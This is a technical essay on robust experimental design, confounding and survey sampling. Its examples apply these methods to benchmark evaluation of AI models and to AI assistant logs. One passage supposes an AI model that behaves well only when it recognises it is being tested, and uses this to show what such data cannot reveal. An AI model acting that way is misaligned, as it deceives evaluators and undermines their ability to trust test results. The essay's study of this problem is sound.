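Wiens proved in 1992 that, on a continuous range, every design with a fixed, finite set of points has an infinite worst-case error, including designs that approximate the best theoretical density. The remainder can be a set of spikes that are arbitrarily tall but so narrow that their total size stays within the limit. If the spikes fall exactly on the measured points, the fitted line can be wrong by any amount. Wiens considered such remainders too unlikely to worry about and used fixed points anyway. He later acknowledged that this practice had become controversial.

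Waite and Woods (2020), in *Minimax efficient random experimental design strategies*, solve the problem by taking a good fixed pattern of points and shifting all of it by the same random amount, drawn uniformly from a small interval, or from a small cube if there are several variables. The pattern keeps its shape, so it still determines the coefficients well. A narrow spike can now affect only a small share of the possible draws, and the expected loss has a finite upper bound.

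Their argument assumes that the true function is fixed independently of the draw, which they describe as Nature being passive. If the function could change in response to the chosen points, randomisation would gain nothing. In AI testing, the assumption is reasonable when the evaluator draws the questions after the model is finished, but doubtful when developers can train on a published subset.

The same reasoning applies to a finite pool. Suppose the true marks of 1,000 questions typically depart from the target line by 0.045. For any fixed subset of 100 that matches the pool's average difficulty, the plain average is wrong by 0.13 in the worst case. If the evaluator instead draws 100 questions at random, the remainder typically moves the average by about 0.004. Random noise with σ = 0.5 moves it by 0.05 in either case. The remainder is already set before the draw, so it is very unlikely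 to line up with the random subset, even though that subset may be no better composed than the fixed one.

A randomly drawn design can still have a high risk. Waite and Woods examine how often this happens in a small problem where the working model is correct and only the point of prediction is unknown. The best fixed design has a worst-case risk of 2.75σ². Choosing at random among eight designs, with suitable probabilities, lowers the limit on expected risk to 1.55σ². The drawn design has at least a 68 percent chance of having a smaller risk than the fixed design's worst case.

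Randomisation loses some precision when the model is right. Waite and Woods fit a quadratic in three variables with 12 measurements and allow for a modest remainder. With that remainder, the random design's typical prediction error is guaranteed to be at most 34 percent higher than the best fixed design's error would be if the model were exactly right. When the model is exactly right, the random design is usually about 70 percent as efficient as the fixed one.

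*Jittering and Clustering* (Wiens, 2024) applies random placement to the older minimax designs. Huber's best density for a straight line at v = 0.5 is proportional to x² + 0.325, so it is about four times as high at the ends as in the middle. Jittering draws points from small intervals spaced according to this density. MAXBIAS is 2 if those intervals cover half the range and 10 if they cover a tenth. As with the fixed subset and its minimum of N/k, the worst case depends on how much of the pool the design could have reached. Taking one point from each interval gave lower and steadier losses than drawing all the points independently.

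Clustering draws points near the positions that the classical design would use, and v controls how far from those positions the points can be. It does not require the best density. For a straight line, increasing v from 0.04 to 0.5 raises the variance by 10 percent and cuts the maximum squared bias from 319 to 2.67.

*Optimal minimax random designs for weighted least squares estimators* draws points at random and weights them by inverse probability, so it changes the fit as well as the selection. With those weights, the best sampling density for fitting a straight line is proportional to 1 + 3x² when the noise is small relative to the permitted remainder.

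### How large a remainder to allow

All these guarantees depend on a limit that someone has to set before seeing any data. Hu and Wiens (2026), in *Minimax Robust Designs for M-Estimated Models*, leave v to the user and call v = 0.5 a typical choice. The meaning of this value depends on the sizes of the pool and the test, even though it sounds like an even balance. For k questions from a pool of N, the largest typical remainder it allows for is σ/√(kN). With σ = 0.5, this is 0.025 for ten questions from a pool of 40, and 0.0016 for 100 questions from a pool of 1,000.

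The bend in the running example is 0.045, which exceeds both figures. The remainder on individual questions can be much larger, because if each question has its own true mark, the remainder includes that question's peculiarities as well as the bend. For example, if an AI model always passes half the questions of medium difficulty and always fails the other half, the remainder is about 0.5 on each of them. A realistic v for a large benchmark is therefore very close to 1.

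When the remainder is larger than the limit, the guarantee no longer holds, and doubling the remainder quadruples the squared bias. The design is still usable, but a more even spread of weight would have a lower worst case. Longer tests make the remainder more likely to exceed the limit, because τ²/k shrinks as k grows while the true relationship between difficulty and marks stays the same. An evaluator who keeps v at 0.5 and uses ten times as many questions is in effect assuming that the model has become more accurate.

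### Noise, outliers and many variables

The formulas assume independent noise with equal variance, but the noise in test marks is rarely like this. Marks vary more on questions that the AI model passes about half the time, and the model tends to pass or fail paraphrases of a question together. *A Note on Minimax Robustness of Designs Against Correlated or Heteroscedastic Responses* (Wiens, 2024) proves that the same designs remain minimax over broad classes of correlated and unequal noise, because the worst case in each class is independent noise with the largest variance allowed.

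This result shows which design is best, but the error may still be large. If every pair of errors has a correlation of 0.1, the class has to allow for 1 + 0.1(k − 1) times the original variance, where k is the number of questions. For a test of 100 questions, that is about 11 times.

Outliers matter less for marks between 0 and 1 than for outcomes such as the cost of an agent's run, where one runaway session can tilt the fitted line. M-estimation limits the influence of large residuals. Hu and Wiens show that using it instead of least squares hardly affects the choice of points. In large samples, the least-squares designs remain optimal for M-estimation apart from a change in v, which is at most 0.11 when the noise is normal. On a pool of 20 points, they picked cases to make the designs for the two estimators as different as possible, and the designs were still identical after rounding.

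The uniform design's VAR is N times the number of coefficients, which grows with the number of variables. A straight line has two coefficients, but with ten variables a linear model has 11 and a full quadratic has 66, so predictions from the same number of questions become much noisier. The plain average is unaffected because it involves no slopes.

Finding a good design also takes longer. For the quadratic in three variables, Waite and Woods needed about 70 minutes for a thorough search, although a shortcut took only seconds to find a design 97 percent as efficient. Random shifts protect less well because a small cube fills less of the space as variables are added. The shortcut's cubes had sides of 0.27 in a region two units wide. Each covered 0.25 percent of the region with three variables, but a cube with the same sides would cover about two billionths of the region with ten variables.

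## Theory: confounders that were never recorded

Minimax designs exclude most of the confounding problem by definition. Wiens's target line is the one that best fits the true marks of the whole pool, so if an unrecorded variable rises and falls with x, its effect counts as part of the slope. Kong, Yang and Zhong (2026), in *Subdata Selection for Measurement-Constrained Linear Regression under Model Misspecification*, treat every omitted term this way. They absorb whatever a linear function of x can reproduce into the coefficients and count only the remainder as misspecification. When they average over all the shapes the remainder could take, the best subset for prediction is the one that would be best if the linear model were right, but they warn that this average guarantee doesn't cover every structured departure.

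Whether absorbing the confounder is a mistake depends on the question. Suppose an analyst has logs of an AI assistant whose users wrote either detailed instructions (x = 1) or sparse ones (x = −1). Let z be 1 for expert users and −1 for beginners, and let the true chance of success be

0.5 + 0.05x + 0.15z

At a given level of expertise, detail raises the success rate by 0.10. But if experts write 80 percent of the detailed requests and 40 percent of the sparse ones, the logged success rate is 0.22 higher for detailed requests, and 0.12 of that difference comes from the writers' expertise. The 0.22 difference is the right one for forecasting how often the next detailed request will succeed, while a company deciding whether to teach its users to write more detail needs the 0.10 effect. Kong and colleagues' method, like Wiens's, is designed to estimate the 0.22 difference.

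In *Experimental Design Issues in Big Data. The Question of Bias*, Pesce, Riccomagno and Wynn (2017) address the 0.10 by asking whether a well-chosen design can protect the estimated effect of x from a variable z that the fitted model omits.

### Two biases in one formula

Their model has a term of interest f(x)′θ and a confounding term g(z)′φ. Pesce and Riccomagno later added h(x)′ψ, the omitted term that depends on the recorded variables.

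The analyst chooses k rows and fits only f(x)′θ by least squares. Let M₁₁, M₁₂ and M₁₃ be the averages of ff′, fh′ and fg′ over those rows. The alias matrix from Box and Draper's problem is A = M₁₁⁻¹M₁₂, and z has an alias matrix of its own, C = M₁₁⁻¹M₁₃. On average the fitted coefficients miss θ by Aψ + Cφ, so their mean squared error matrix is

(σ²/k) M₁₁⁻¹ + (Aψ + Cφ)(Aψ + Cφ)′

Adding up the diagonal and dividing by σ²/k gives the total error in units of the sampling variance:

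tr M₁₁⁻¹ + (k/σ²) [ |Aψ|² + |Cφ|² + 2(Aψ)′(Cφ) ]

Pesce and Riccomagno mistakenly write the factor k/σ² as (N/σ)², where N is the sample size, which overstates the bias a hundredfold for a sample of 100. Their last line also omits the factor of 2 in front of the cross term. The error matrix in Wiens's 2025 paper matches the one given here.

The 2 matters because the two biases can cancel. In the running example, the bent curve has a true mark of 0.75 at medium difficulty. Suppose leaked questions, equally common at every difficulty, raise the average mark by 0.10. With half the questions at each end, the bend lowers the estimate at medium difficulty by 0.15 and the leaks raise it by 0.10, giving 0.70. Moving the questions inward until the average of x² is ⅓ reduces the bend's effect to 0.05, and the estimate becomes 0.80. The error is 0.05 in size both times, but the formula without the 2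 would show the squared bias falling by more than half.

Pesce and Riccomagno point out that if the cross term is zero, one can minimise the two biases separately, choosing x to deal with the bend and z to deal with the confounder. This is easiest when the chosen rows have the same mix of z at every value of x. In a model with an intercept, z then shifts the intercept by its average effect and does not change the slopes. The cross term involves only the intercept, so it is zero if z's average effect in the subset is zero. If only the slopes matter, it is enough to have the same mix of z at every value of x.

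### A design with a limit on bias

Montepiedra and Fedorov (1997), in *Minimum bias designs with constraints*, had worked on the recorded part of this problem. As Pesce and Riccomagno set it out, they look for the design with the largest det M₁₁ among those that satisfy

(k/σ²) ψ′M₂₁M₁₁⁻¹M₁₂ψ ≤ B

where M₂₁ is M₁₂ transposed. The left side is the average squared shift of the fitted line at the chosen points, in units of the variance of a plain average. A limit of B = 1 therefore lets the line shift by one standard error.

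For a straight line fitted to a quadratic, the best design has c = √B/a, capped at 1, where c is again the average square of the difficulties and a is the curvature relative to the sampling error. In the running example with 100 questions, a is 3, so B = 1 gives c = ⅓, which happens to be the value that also removes the bias from the pool average. With 1,000 questions, B = 1 would give a c of about 0.11, because the standard error is smaller and the limit that B sets shrinks with it.

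An analyst can check any proposed design point by point. A design that uses up the whole allowance is optimal if some number λ ≥ 0, the price of bias, satisfies

d₁(x) + λd₂(x) ≤ p − λB

at every x in the pool. Here p is the number of coefficients and d₁(x) is the variance of the prediction at x, in units of σ²/k. If r(x) is the omitted term and s(x) the shift it causes in the fitted line, both multiplied by √k/σ, then d₂ is s² − 2sr. A point where the line has shifted in the opposite direction to the omitted term has a positive d₂, since another measurement there would pull the line back. In the example with 100 questions, λ = ½ makes the two sides equal at every difficulty. The criterion thus has no preference among designs with c = ⅓ and averages of zero for x and x³.

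This rule requires ψ. In *New criteria for robust integer-valued designs in linear models*, Adewale and Wiens (2006) note that Montepiedra and Fedorov assumed a known true model, which the experimenter simplifies for the sake of economy. Adewale and Wiens instead limit the average bias over all remainders of a given size, so they need no formula for the true model. *Efficient designs with minimal aliasing* reverses the problem by making the alias matrix as small as possible while keeping a set level of efficiency.

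None of this carries over to an unrecorded confounder, because calculating M₁₃ takes the value of z in every row.

### Two groups and four points

Pesce and colleagues' simplest example is a clinical trial with a treated group and a control group. The groups are the same size and are coded x = 1 and x = −1, and their average values of z are z̄₁ and z̄₂. The least-squares slope has bias φ(z̄₁ − z̄₂)/2, which is zero when the two averages are equal. In the assistant's logs the averages are 0.6 and −0.2, so the slope is 0.11 on average instead of 0.05. If the logs record who is an expert, the analyst can choose rows so that experts wrote half of each group, and the average slope is then 0.05.

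Equal averages are enough only because z enters linearly. If success also depended on the square of a user's years of experience, the averages of the squares would have to match too. Pesce and colleagues list three ways to balance z: dividing the rows into strata, pairing treated and control cases with similar values of z, and matching on the propensity score, the estimated chance that a case with given characteristics receives the treatment.

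The designs of Box and Draper and of Wiens choose rows by x. With two groups, no such rule changes the bias, because on average 80 percent of the detailed requests and 40 percent of the sparse ones come from experts, no matter which requests the rule picks.

Pesce and colleagues' next example has three levels of x and only four possible rows (x, z): (1, 1), (0, 1), (0, −1) and (−1, −1). In the logs, this would mean only experts write detailed instructions, only beginners write sparse ones, and both write ordinary ones. The working model is θ₀ + θ₁x. The table lists the bias in each coefficient, the variance term tr M₁₁⁻¹, and the bias term in units of kφ²/σ².

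| Rows used | Bias of slope | Bias of intercept | Variance term | Bias term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four equally | φ | 0 | 3 | 1 |
| (1, 1) and (0, 1) equally | 0 | φ | 6 | 1 |
| Mostly (0, −1) and (−1, −1) | 0.48φ | −0.68φ | 4.48 | 0.69 |

With equal weights, the estimated slope includes the whole effect of z. Keeping only the experts' rows moves this bias from the slope to the intercept, because z no longer varies. The slope is unbiased only if all the weight on the four rows goes to experts or all of it goes to beginners. Either choice doubles the variance of the slope for the same number of measurements, or quadruples it if the analyst instead discards half of an existing dataset.

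The last column is little help in finding this solution. It adds the squared biases of the intercept and the slope, so the first two designs both score 1, even though one of them gets the effect of interest exactly right. An analyst who wants the effect of x should leave the intercept out of the criterion. Keeping the experts' rows also requires knowing which rows are theirs.

### Alice and Bob

Pesce and colleagues present the choice of weights as a game. Alice wants precise coefficients and controls α, the share of each user group's rows with the higher of that group's two levels of detail. Bob wants little bias and controls β, the share of rows from experts. The four rows, in the order given above, have weights αβ, (1 − α)β, α(1 − β) and (1 − α)(1 − β). At a Nash equilibrium, neither player can do better by changing only their own number.

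The paper reports two equilibria, α = β = ½ (the first row of the table) and α = 0.593, β = 0.083 (the last row). At both points, a very small move changes nothing to a first approximation, but neither fits the definition of an equilibrium. At the first, Bob's bias term is at a peak, and he could cut it from 1 to about 0.63 by moving β to 0.09 or 0.91. At the second, he could cut it from 0.69 to 0.58 by moving β to about 0.91. Alice would then lower α to 0.41, Bob would return to about 0.09, and the cycle would continue.

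If Alice and Bob cooperate and kφ²/σ² is 1, equal weights give the smallest total error. This holds when confounding is weak or samples are small. Once kφ²/σ² exceeds 2, taking more rows from one user group reduces the total error. With φ = 0.15 and σ = 0.5, this starts at 23 rows.

Pesce and colleagues suggest that Bob choose at random when nobody knows the confounder's form, and they describe randomisation as a minimax strategy. Their formula doesn't quite support this. It finds the worst confounder separately for each draw and then averages the results, and by that measure some fixed arrangement always does at least as well as a random one. Randomisation has an advantage only if the confounder's form is fixed before the draw, a condition Waite and Woods call a passive Nature.

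Neither paper claims to have a usable method. Pesce and colleagues call theirs "preliminary work", and Pesce and Riccomagno write that "still much work is needed" to turn the theory into an algorithm for choosing subsets. They prove an optimality theorem for the three-term model, but it concerns the determinant of an information matrix that contains all the terms, including z. They leave its connection to the mean squared error, the quantity that bias affects, to future work. From experiments on simulated data with both kinds of error, they conclude that existing algorithms suit data with many rows and few variables.

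### Two worlds with the same records

No algorithm can solve the problem in general. To see why, suppose that z always equals x. In one world, x has an effect of 2 and z has none, so the outcome is 2x plus noise. In another, x and z each have an effect of 1, so the outcome is x + z plus noise, which is again 2x plus noise. Every row has the same x and the same distribution of outcomes in both worlds. A selection rule therefore picks any given subset with the same probability in both, and any estimate computed from the selected rows has the same distribution. Since the true effect of x is 2 in one world and 1 in the other, the estimate is off by at least ½ on average in at least one of them. Using all the data doesn't help, because the whole pool is one of the possible subsets.

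Recording z wouldn't help here either, because the new column would be a copy of x. The subset that worked in the four-point example needed two rows with the same z and different x, and this pool has no such pair.

Even when x and z differ, the two worlds can be indistinguishable if nobody has recorded z. Let z be x plus some normal noise u that is independent of x. In the world with two effects of 1, the outcome is 2x + u plus the ordinary noise. If the ordinary noise in the other world is normal and its variance equals the combined variance of u and the ordinary noise in the first, the records of x and the outcome again have the same distribution in both worlds.

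The same argument applies to an AI model that behaves well whenever it recognises a test. If it recognises every item in the pool as a test, no selection of those items can show how it behaves when it doesn't recognise one. Similarly, if all the good answers in a training pool are long, a model can't learn from that pool to separate quality from length.

### What the pool must contain

Selection can therefore remove confounding only if the pool records z, or a proxy for it, and contains cases that don't follow the usual correlation between x and z. In *Causal Inference*, Hernán and Robins (2020) list exchangeability and positivity among the conditions for learning an effect from observational data. Exchangeability means that, among cases with the same recorded characteristics, the groups being compared would have had the same outcomes under the same treatment. Positivity, also called overlap,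 means that each kind of case has some chance of receiving every treatment.

Even when the groups overlap, the overlap can be small. Suppose the logs hold 5,000 detailed and 5,000 sparse requests, and experts wrote 95 percent of the detailed ones and 5 percent of the sparse ones. There are then only 250 detailed requests from non-experts and 250 sparse requests from experts. To balance expertise with equal numbers of every combination, the analyst can keep only 250 rows of each, or 1,000 in total. With σ = 0.5, this raises the standard error of the gap between the groups from 0.010 to 0.032. The smaller dataset is still much better, because balancing removes a bias of 0.27.

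Balancing on an imperfect record of z removes only part of the bias. In the milder case, where experts write 80 percent of the detailed requests and 40 percent of the others, suppose the logs contain only a job title that correctly identifies experts and beginners nine times out of ten. Balancing job titles reduces the bias in the gap from 0.12 to 0.05. Some bias remains because, even among requests with an expert's title, a larger share of the detailed ones come from real experts.

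A stand-in can still work perfectly if it lies on the causal path between z and x. Pesce and colleagues describe Judea Pearl's backdoor theorem, which identifies the variables an analyst must hold fixed, given a causal diagram. Suppose experts write more detail only because more of them have taken a course on writing instructions. If the logs show who took the course, balancing course attendance removes the confounding, even though expertise is unrecorded and still affects success. The theorem also rules out holding fixed any consequence of x. For example, longer instructions may lead the assistant to write longer replies, so choosing rows with replies of equal length could remove part of the effect the analyst wants to measure.

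When there is no record of which test questions leaked, publication date may serve as a proxy. Questions written after an AI model's training ended can't have been in its training data, so we can use them to measure how scores change with difficulty in the absence of such leaks. This works only if the new questions include both easy and hard ones. It also relies on a causal diagram, and we can't verify from the data that the diagram is complete.

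### Assigning x and drawing rows

Statisticians use "randomisation" for two procedures that affect confounding differently. Random selection draws rows by lot from a pool in which x and z already have their values, whereas random assignment sets x itself by lot. Imai, King and Stuart (2008), in *Misunderstandings between experimentalists and observationalists about causal inference*, split the error of an estimated effect into four parts. Two come from differences between the people or cases studied and the target population, one from recorded characteristics and one from unrecorded ones. The other two come from the same kinds of differences between the treated and untreated groups. Random selection makes only the first two parts zero on average, and random assignment only the last two.

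A random subset of the assistant's logs thus reproduces the gap of 0.22, since it keeps the same mix of users. If a coin flip instead decides whether each request gets detailed instructions, experts and beginners are equally likely to be in either group. Chance still leaves some imbalance, which typically shifts the gap by about 0.02 with 100 requests in each group. This imbalance shrinks as the groups grow, so it behaves like variance error.

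Imai and colleagues illustrate the difference with two studies of breast cancer treatment. One randomly assigned 237 women to mastectomy or breast-conserving surgery, but these women had agreed to take part and were able to travel to the hospital. The other used records of about 5,000 patients from five states and four metropolitan areas, who represented the population better but had not been assigned treatments at random. A researcher can discard rows from such records until the groups match. This balances the recorded variables and whatever part of the unrecorded ones is correlated with them, but it depends on the records containing good matches, and in bad cases it can increase the bias. An experimenter avoids that danger by grouping similar cases into blocks and then assigning treatments at random within each block. Imai and colleagues therefore endorse a 1978 rule from Box and his co-authors,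 "block what you can and randomize what you cannot".

Assignment creates observations that the pool doesn't contain, which selection alone can't do. But Pesce and colleagues note that setting a variable makes it impossible to learn how it varies naturally, and that the results carry over only if a value set by the experimenter has the same effect as one that arose naturally. For example, detail that a rewriting tool adds might not help as much as detail from a user who knows the task.

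Evaluators of AI systems can often assign x more easily than doctors can, since they can run the same task under both conditions. To measure the effect of leaked questions, *LeakScale* (2026) compares two adapted versions of a model on each family of related tasks. Only one version has been exposed to the benchmark material, while task difficulty and the amount of other training are the same for both, so the difference in score is an effect of exposure. But evaluators can't assign a question's difficulty, so they have to estimate its effect by comparing different questions, which may also differ in other ways.

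When experiments are too expensive to run at scale, a small one can accompany a large log. Jin and Syrgkanis (2026), in *The Partial Testimony of Logs*, consider logs in which users chose their own language model and the same user traits influenced both that choice and their judgement of the output. They prove that a small randomised experiment, combined with a simulator that replays candidate models on stored requests, is enough to recover the value of each model. The logs reduce the estimation error but aren't needed for a valid comparison.

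Such an experiment can expose bias in an estimate made from the logs, but it can't remove that bias without a further assumption, such as that the required correction varies smoothly from one kind of case to another. Fawkes, O'Riordan and colleagues (2025) prove this in *The Hardness of Validating Observational Studies with Experimental Data*.

The design problem is then to choose which experiments to run. *Observationally Informed Adaptive Causal Experimental Design* (2026) starts with a model fitted to confounded data and chooses experiments that reveal how to correct it. *Learning What to Learn* (2025) chooses both the experiment and the weight to put on each source, and doesn't require the researcher to set a limit on the bias of the observational estimates. It compares each design with the best that someone who knew the bias could do. In its two-parameter example, the same quantity has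 an observational estimate with variance σ² and an experimental one with variance v². The observational estimate never gets a weight above v²/(σ² + v²), which would be the best weight if it were unbiased. If the experimental estimate has nine times the variance of the observational one, for example, the observational estimate gets at most 90 percent of the weight.

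## Survey sampling: balanced selection against random selection

Many evaluators want to estimate the average score an AI model would get on the whole pool, which is a simpler target than a causal effect. Survey statisticians call this a finite-population problem. The pool is a fixed list of items, each with a value, and the task is to estimate the average of all the values after observing some of them. Confounders don't distort this target. The difficulty is choosing which items to observe. One school of statisticians picks a sample that resembles the pool on the recorded variables, and the other selects items at random.

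### Twenty-nine Italian districts

In 1929 Corrado Gini and Luigi Galvani chose 29 of the 214 districts in the 1921 Italian census so that the averages of seven important variables almost exactly matched those of the whole country. Jerzy Neyman showed in 1934 that the same districts differed substantially from the country on other important variables (Brewer, 2014, *Three controversies in the history of survey sampling*).

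Neyman also objected to the size of the units. Matching seven averages was so hard that Gini and Galvani had sampled districts rather than Italy's 8,354 communes. A sample of 15 percent of the communes would have had more than 1,200 units instead of 29, and Neyman showed that its expected accuracy would be considerably higher. An evaluator who runs three whole categories of a benchmark, rather than some questions from every category, has the same problem.

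Neyman's alternative was random selection. A large random sample comes close to the pool on every variable, recorded or not, and the evaluator can use probability theory to calculate how close to expect it to be. Random selection then dominated official statistics for decades. In 1966, Brewer visited the US Census Bureau hoping to discuss population models with Morris Hansen, who had led its sampling work. Hansen replied "We don't need models" and changed the subject.

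### Royall and Herson: a wrong model and a balanced sample

Richard Royall reopened the argument in 1970. He reasoned that predicting unmeasured items requires some link between them and the measured ones, which a model supplies. In *The Model Based (Prediction) Approach to Finite Population Sampling Theory*, he illustrates this with 32 hospitals that discharged 3.1 patients per bed in a month. At that ratio, a hospital with 400 beds would discharge about 1,240 patients. Nobody would apply the ratio to French hospitals after sampling only American ones, and Royall argues that this would be just as true if random selection had happened to leave the French ones out.

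The hospital calculation is a ratio estimator. It divides the sample's total outcome by its total size and multiplies the result by the average size in the population. It has the smallest variance of any unbiased linear estimator if the outcome y is proportional to the size x, apart from noise with variance σ²x. For a sample that is a small part of the population, the variance of the estimated average is roughly

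σ²x̄² / (n x̄ₛ)

where n is the sample size, x̄ the average size in the population and x̄ₛ the average in the sample. The formula favours large units, and Royall at first recommended taking the n largest.

To see the danger, suppose an evaluator wants the average cost of running an agent on a pool of tasks. Each task comes with a document of x pages, and the average length is 10. The working model says that cost is proportional to length. In truth there is also a fixed cost, and the expected cost in cents is

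y = 5 + 2x

so the true average is 25. If the evaluator runs long tasks that average 20 pages, they cost 45 cents on average, or 2.25 cents per page. Multiplying by 10 pages gives 22.5 cents. The estimate is too low because long documents spread the fixed cost over more pages. In general, if the omitted constant is α, the bias of the estimated average is α(x̄ − x̄ₛ)/x̄ₛ, which here is 5 × (10 − 20)/20 = −2.5.

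Suppose the evaluator instead chooses tasks that average 10 pages. They cost 25 cents on average, or 2.5 cents per page, and the estimate is 25. The bias is gone, even though the model is as wrong as before. Royall and Herson proved in 1973 that this works for other omitted terms too. Balancing the average of x² protects against an omitted quadratic term, and so on for higher powers. Box and Draper had already derived the same moment matching for experiments. *Balanced samples and robust Bayesian inference in finite population sampling* extends the idea to Bayesian estimates, where omitting an important regressor does not change the posterior distribution if the sample is balanced.

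In a balanced sample, the ratio estimator equals the plain average because the sample and population mean lengths are equal and cancel, so the protection comes from selection alone. In the sample of long tasks, however, the plain average would have been 45 cents, so using the ratio model removed most of the error even though the model was wrong.

If the model is right, a balanced sample is somewhat less precise than a sample of long tasks. Choosing tasks of twice the average length halves the variance. Suppose the cost of a 10-page task has a standard deviation of 10 cents. With n tasks, the mean squared error is then 100/n for the balanced sample and 50/n + 6.25 for the sample of long tasks, so the balanced sample is better when n is greater than eight.

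### Hansen, Madow and Tepping's reply

Hansen, Madow and Tepping answered in 1983 by simulating a population in which a line through the origin looked like a good model but the true line had a small positive intercept. According to *Impact of Frequentist and Bayesian Methods on Survey Sampling Practice* (Rao, 2011), they divided the population into strata by size and drew a simple random sample from each, with an allocation close to the one that minimises variance. Agencies commonly sample businesses this way because a few large firms account for much of the total. With 100 units, the model's 95 percent confidence intervals contained the true average only about 70 percent of the time. Intervals from a model-assisted method, which uses a model but relies on the selection probabilities for its validity, contained it 94.4 percent of the time.

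Later software lets us see where the error comes from. In *HMT*, Valliant, Dever and Kreuter describe a function that generates such a population, with strata that have roughly equal totals of x. In the PracTools (2024) code, x averages 10, the expected outcome is 0.4 + 0.25x, and the noise has variance 0.0625x^1.5, so the true average outcome is 2.9. With ten such strata, the one with the smallest units contains about 30 percent of the population, and the one with the largest contains about 3 percent.

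Taking ten units from every stratum gives a sample whose units have an average size of 14.8, well above the population average of 10. The ratio estimator is then biased by 0.4 × (10 − 14.8)/14.8, or −0.13. An ordinary least-squares test on the same 100 units would detect the intercept only about one time in five. A test that weighted the units by their true noise levels would detect it much more often, because the smallest units have almost no noise, but the analyst would have to know those levels.

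The following figures are for this reconstructed population and ignore the small correction for sampling from a finite list:

| Sample of 100 units and estimate | Bias | Standard error | Typical total error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten from each stratum, ratio estimator | −0.13 | 0.13 | 0.19 |
| Ten from each stratum, weighted by stratum size | 0 | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| Same mix of sizes as the population, plain average | 0 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
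| Simple random sample, plain average | 0 | 0.23 | 0.23 |

A bias as large as the standard error would alone lower the coverage of a 95 percent interval to about 83 percent. The published figure of 70 percent suggests that the original experiment had a larger relative bias or intervals that were too narrow. More data would lower the coverage further. Brewer writes that unless the model holds exactly, weighting by selection probability always becomes more efficient beyond some sample size. In this population, with the same allocation, that size is about 13.

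Brewer replies, as the third row of the table shows, that the distortion would not have occurred in a balanced sample. Hansen and his colleagues had tested the model with a sample that deliberately favoured large units, the kind Royall and Herson had warned against ten years earlier. Their experiment is strong evidence against trusting a well-fitting model in an unbalanced sample, but little evidence against balanced selection.

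Valliant (2025) notes in *Some History of Using Models in Survey Sampling* that the discussants of the 1983 paper also criticised it. One of them, Roderick Little, proposed using only models whose estimates approach the truth under the sampling design. For example, if the model gives each stratum its own mean, its best estimate is the ordinary stratified average. Rao objects that some widely used estimators, such as one that applies a single ratio across many small strata, don't seem to correspond to any such model.

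Flexible curves have since narrowed the gap between the two schools. Rao reports that Zheng and Little found predictions from smooth curves called splines to be generally more efficient than weighting, even in large samples. In a separate simulation with stratified samples, Breidt, Claeskens and Opsomer found that correcting such predictions with selection probabilities was sometimes much better than leaving them uncorrected, and never worse.

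### Weighting by inverse selection probability

The second row of the table relies on inverse-probability weighting, which needs no model of the outcome. The Horvitz–Thompson estimator divides each sampled item's mark yᵢ by πᵢ, the item's probability of entering the sample, then adds up the results and divides by N, the number of items in the pool. *Introduction to Survey Sampling* (Brewer and Gregoire, 2009) explains the weight 1/πᵢ as a number of copies, so an item that had one chance in two of being sampled represents itself and one item outside the sample.

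Suppose a benchmark has 900 ordinary questions, of which an AI model passes 80 percent, and 100 hard ones, of which it passes 20 percent. Its average over the pool is 0.74. An evaluator who wants a good look at the hard questions draws 50 at random from each group. The plain average of the sample is about 0.50. Each ordinary question had one chance in 18, however, and each hard one had one chance in two, so the weights are 18 and 2. On average the weighted total is

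50 × 0.8 × 18 + 50 × 0.2 × 2 = 740

and dividing by 1,000 recovers 0.74.

The estimator is unbiased for any set of marks. Item i contributes yᵢ/πᵢ with probability πᵢ and nothing otherwise, so its average contribution is yᵢ. This requires only that every probability is known and above zero, with no assumptions about difficulty, linearity or confounders.

The equal split increases the variance of the overall estimate. In the example, the weighted estimate has a standard error of 0.051, compared with 0.040 for a plain average over 90 ordinary and 10 hard questions. The equal split therefore needs 64 percent more questions for the same precision, but it reduces the standard error for the hard group from 0.126 to 0.057.

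Extreme weights can make a single estimate very inaccurate. If a question with a 1-in-500 chance of selection is drawn, its mark stands for 500 questions, or half of a 1,000-question pool. *Bayes, buttressed by design-based ideas, is the best overarching paradigm* argues that the Horvitz–Thompson estimator has an implicit model and can be very inefficient when that model is far from the truth. The estimator works best when the outcome is roughly proportional to the selection probability, as a firm's sales might be to its number of employees. There is usually little reason to expect this of pass marks.

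Model-assisted estimators average a model's predictions over the whole pool, then correct that average using the weighted prediction errors in the sample. This reduces the variance when the model is good, because its errors vary less than the scores themselves. The estimate still approaches the pool average as the sample grows, even if the model is bad. Evaluators have applied these estimators to benchmarks.

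### Drawing a balanced sample by lot

In this theory, "unbiased" describes the average over all the samples that random selection could have produced. Royall objected that an evaluator has only one of them. In the running example, where the true mark falls with difficulty as 0.75 − 0.3x − 0.15x², suppose a random sample has an average difficulty of 0.1 instead of 0, but the right average of x². The expected estimate is then 0.67, while the true average is 0.70. The evaluator can see the imbalance, and the opposite errors in other possible samples don't correct this estimate. Valliant points out that this error is of the same order as the standard error, so confidence intervals from visibly unbalanced random samples don't have their nominal coverage.

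The remedy is to select at random only among samples that are balanced or nearly balanced. The simplest way is to stratify, which means sorting the questions into bands of difficulty and drawing the same fraction at random from each. The sample then has about the same distribution of difficulty as the full set, and every question has the same chance of selection, so a plain average is unbiased.

Stratification becomes unwieldy with many variables. Five variables with four bands each make 1,024 cells, which is more than the number of questions in most benchmarks. Brewer recommends the cube method (Deville and Tillé, 2004) to anyone who prefers direct balancing. It selects randomly among samples that match the pool's averages exactly or nearly, while keeping the selection probabilities the designer set. Redrawing until a sample looks balanced is easier, but it can change those probabilities,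 because questions with unusual values tend to make a sample unbalanced and so are selected less often.

Balanced sampling can also be combined with unequal selection probabilities. *Stratification by size revisited* shows that a weighted form of balanced sampling, used with the best linear predictor, reaches the smallest possible variance without strata, so stratification by size has no theoretical advantage over it.

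The benefit of balancing depends on how well the recorded variables predict the outcome. In the reconstructed population above, size explains much of the variation, and 100 units balanced on size give an estimate about as accurate as 235 drawn at random. In the running example with σ = 0.5, balancing 100 questions on difficulty improves accuracy only as much as adding about 13 questions, because most of the variation between marks is unrelated to difficulty. Random selection already keeps the error from the bend and the slope small. An evaluator would gain more by balancing on something that predicts individual marks closely, such as the results of earlier AI models.

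Random selection still matters after balancing. Gini and Galvani's sample matched the population on seven variables but not on others, and drawing at random within balanced groups prevents systematic imbalance in those other variables. Royall recommended randomising the selection for this reason. He disagreed with Hansen about whether the selection probabilities should also determine the estimate and its error bar.

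### Meng's identity

In 2018 the statistician Xiao-Li Meng published an exact formula for the error of a plain average, however the sample came about. Let R be 1 for items in the sample and 0 for the rest, and let f be the fraction of the pool that is in it. Then

sample average − pool average = ρ × √((1 − f)/f) × S

where ρ is the correlation between R and the outcome across the whole pool, and S is the standard deviation of the outcome.

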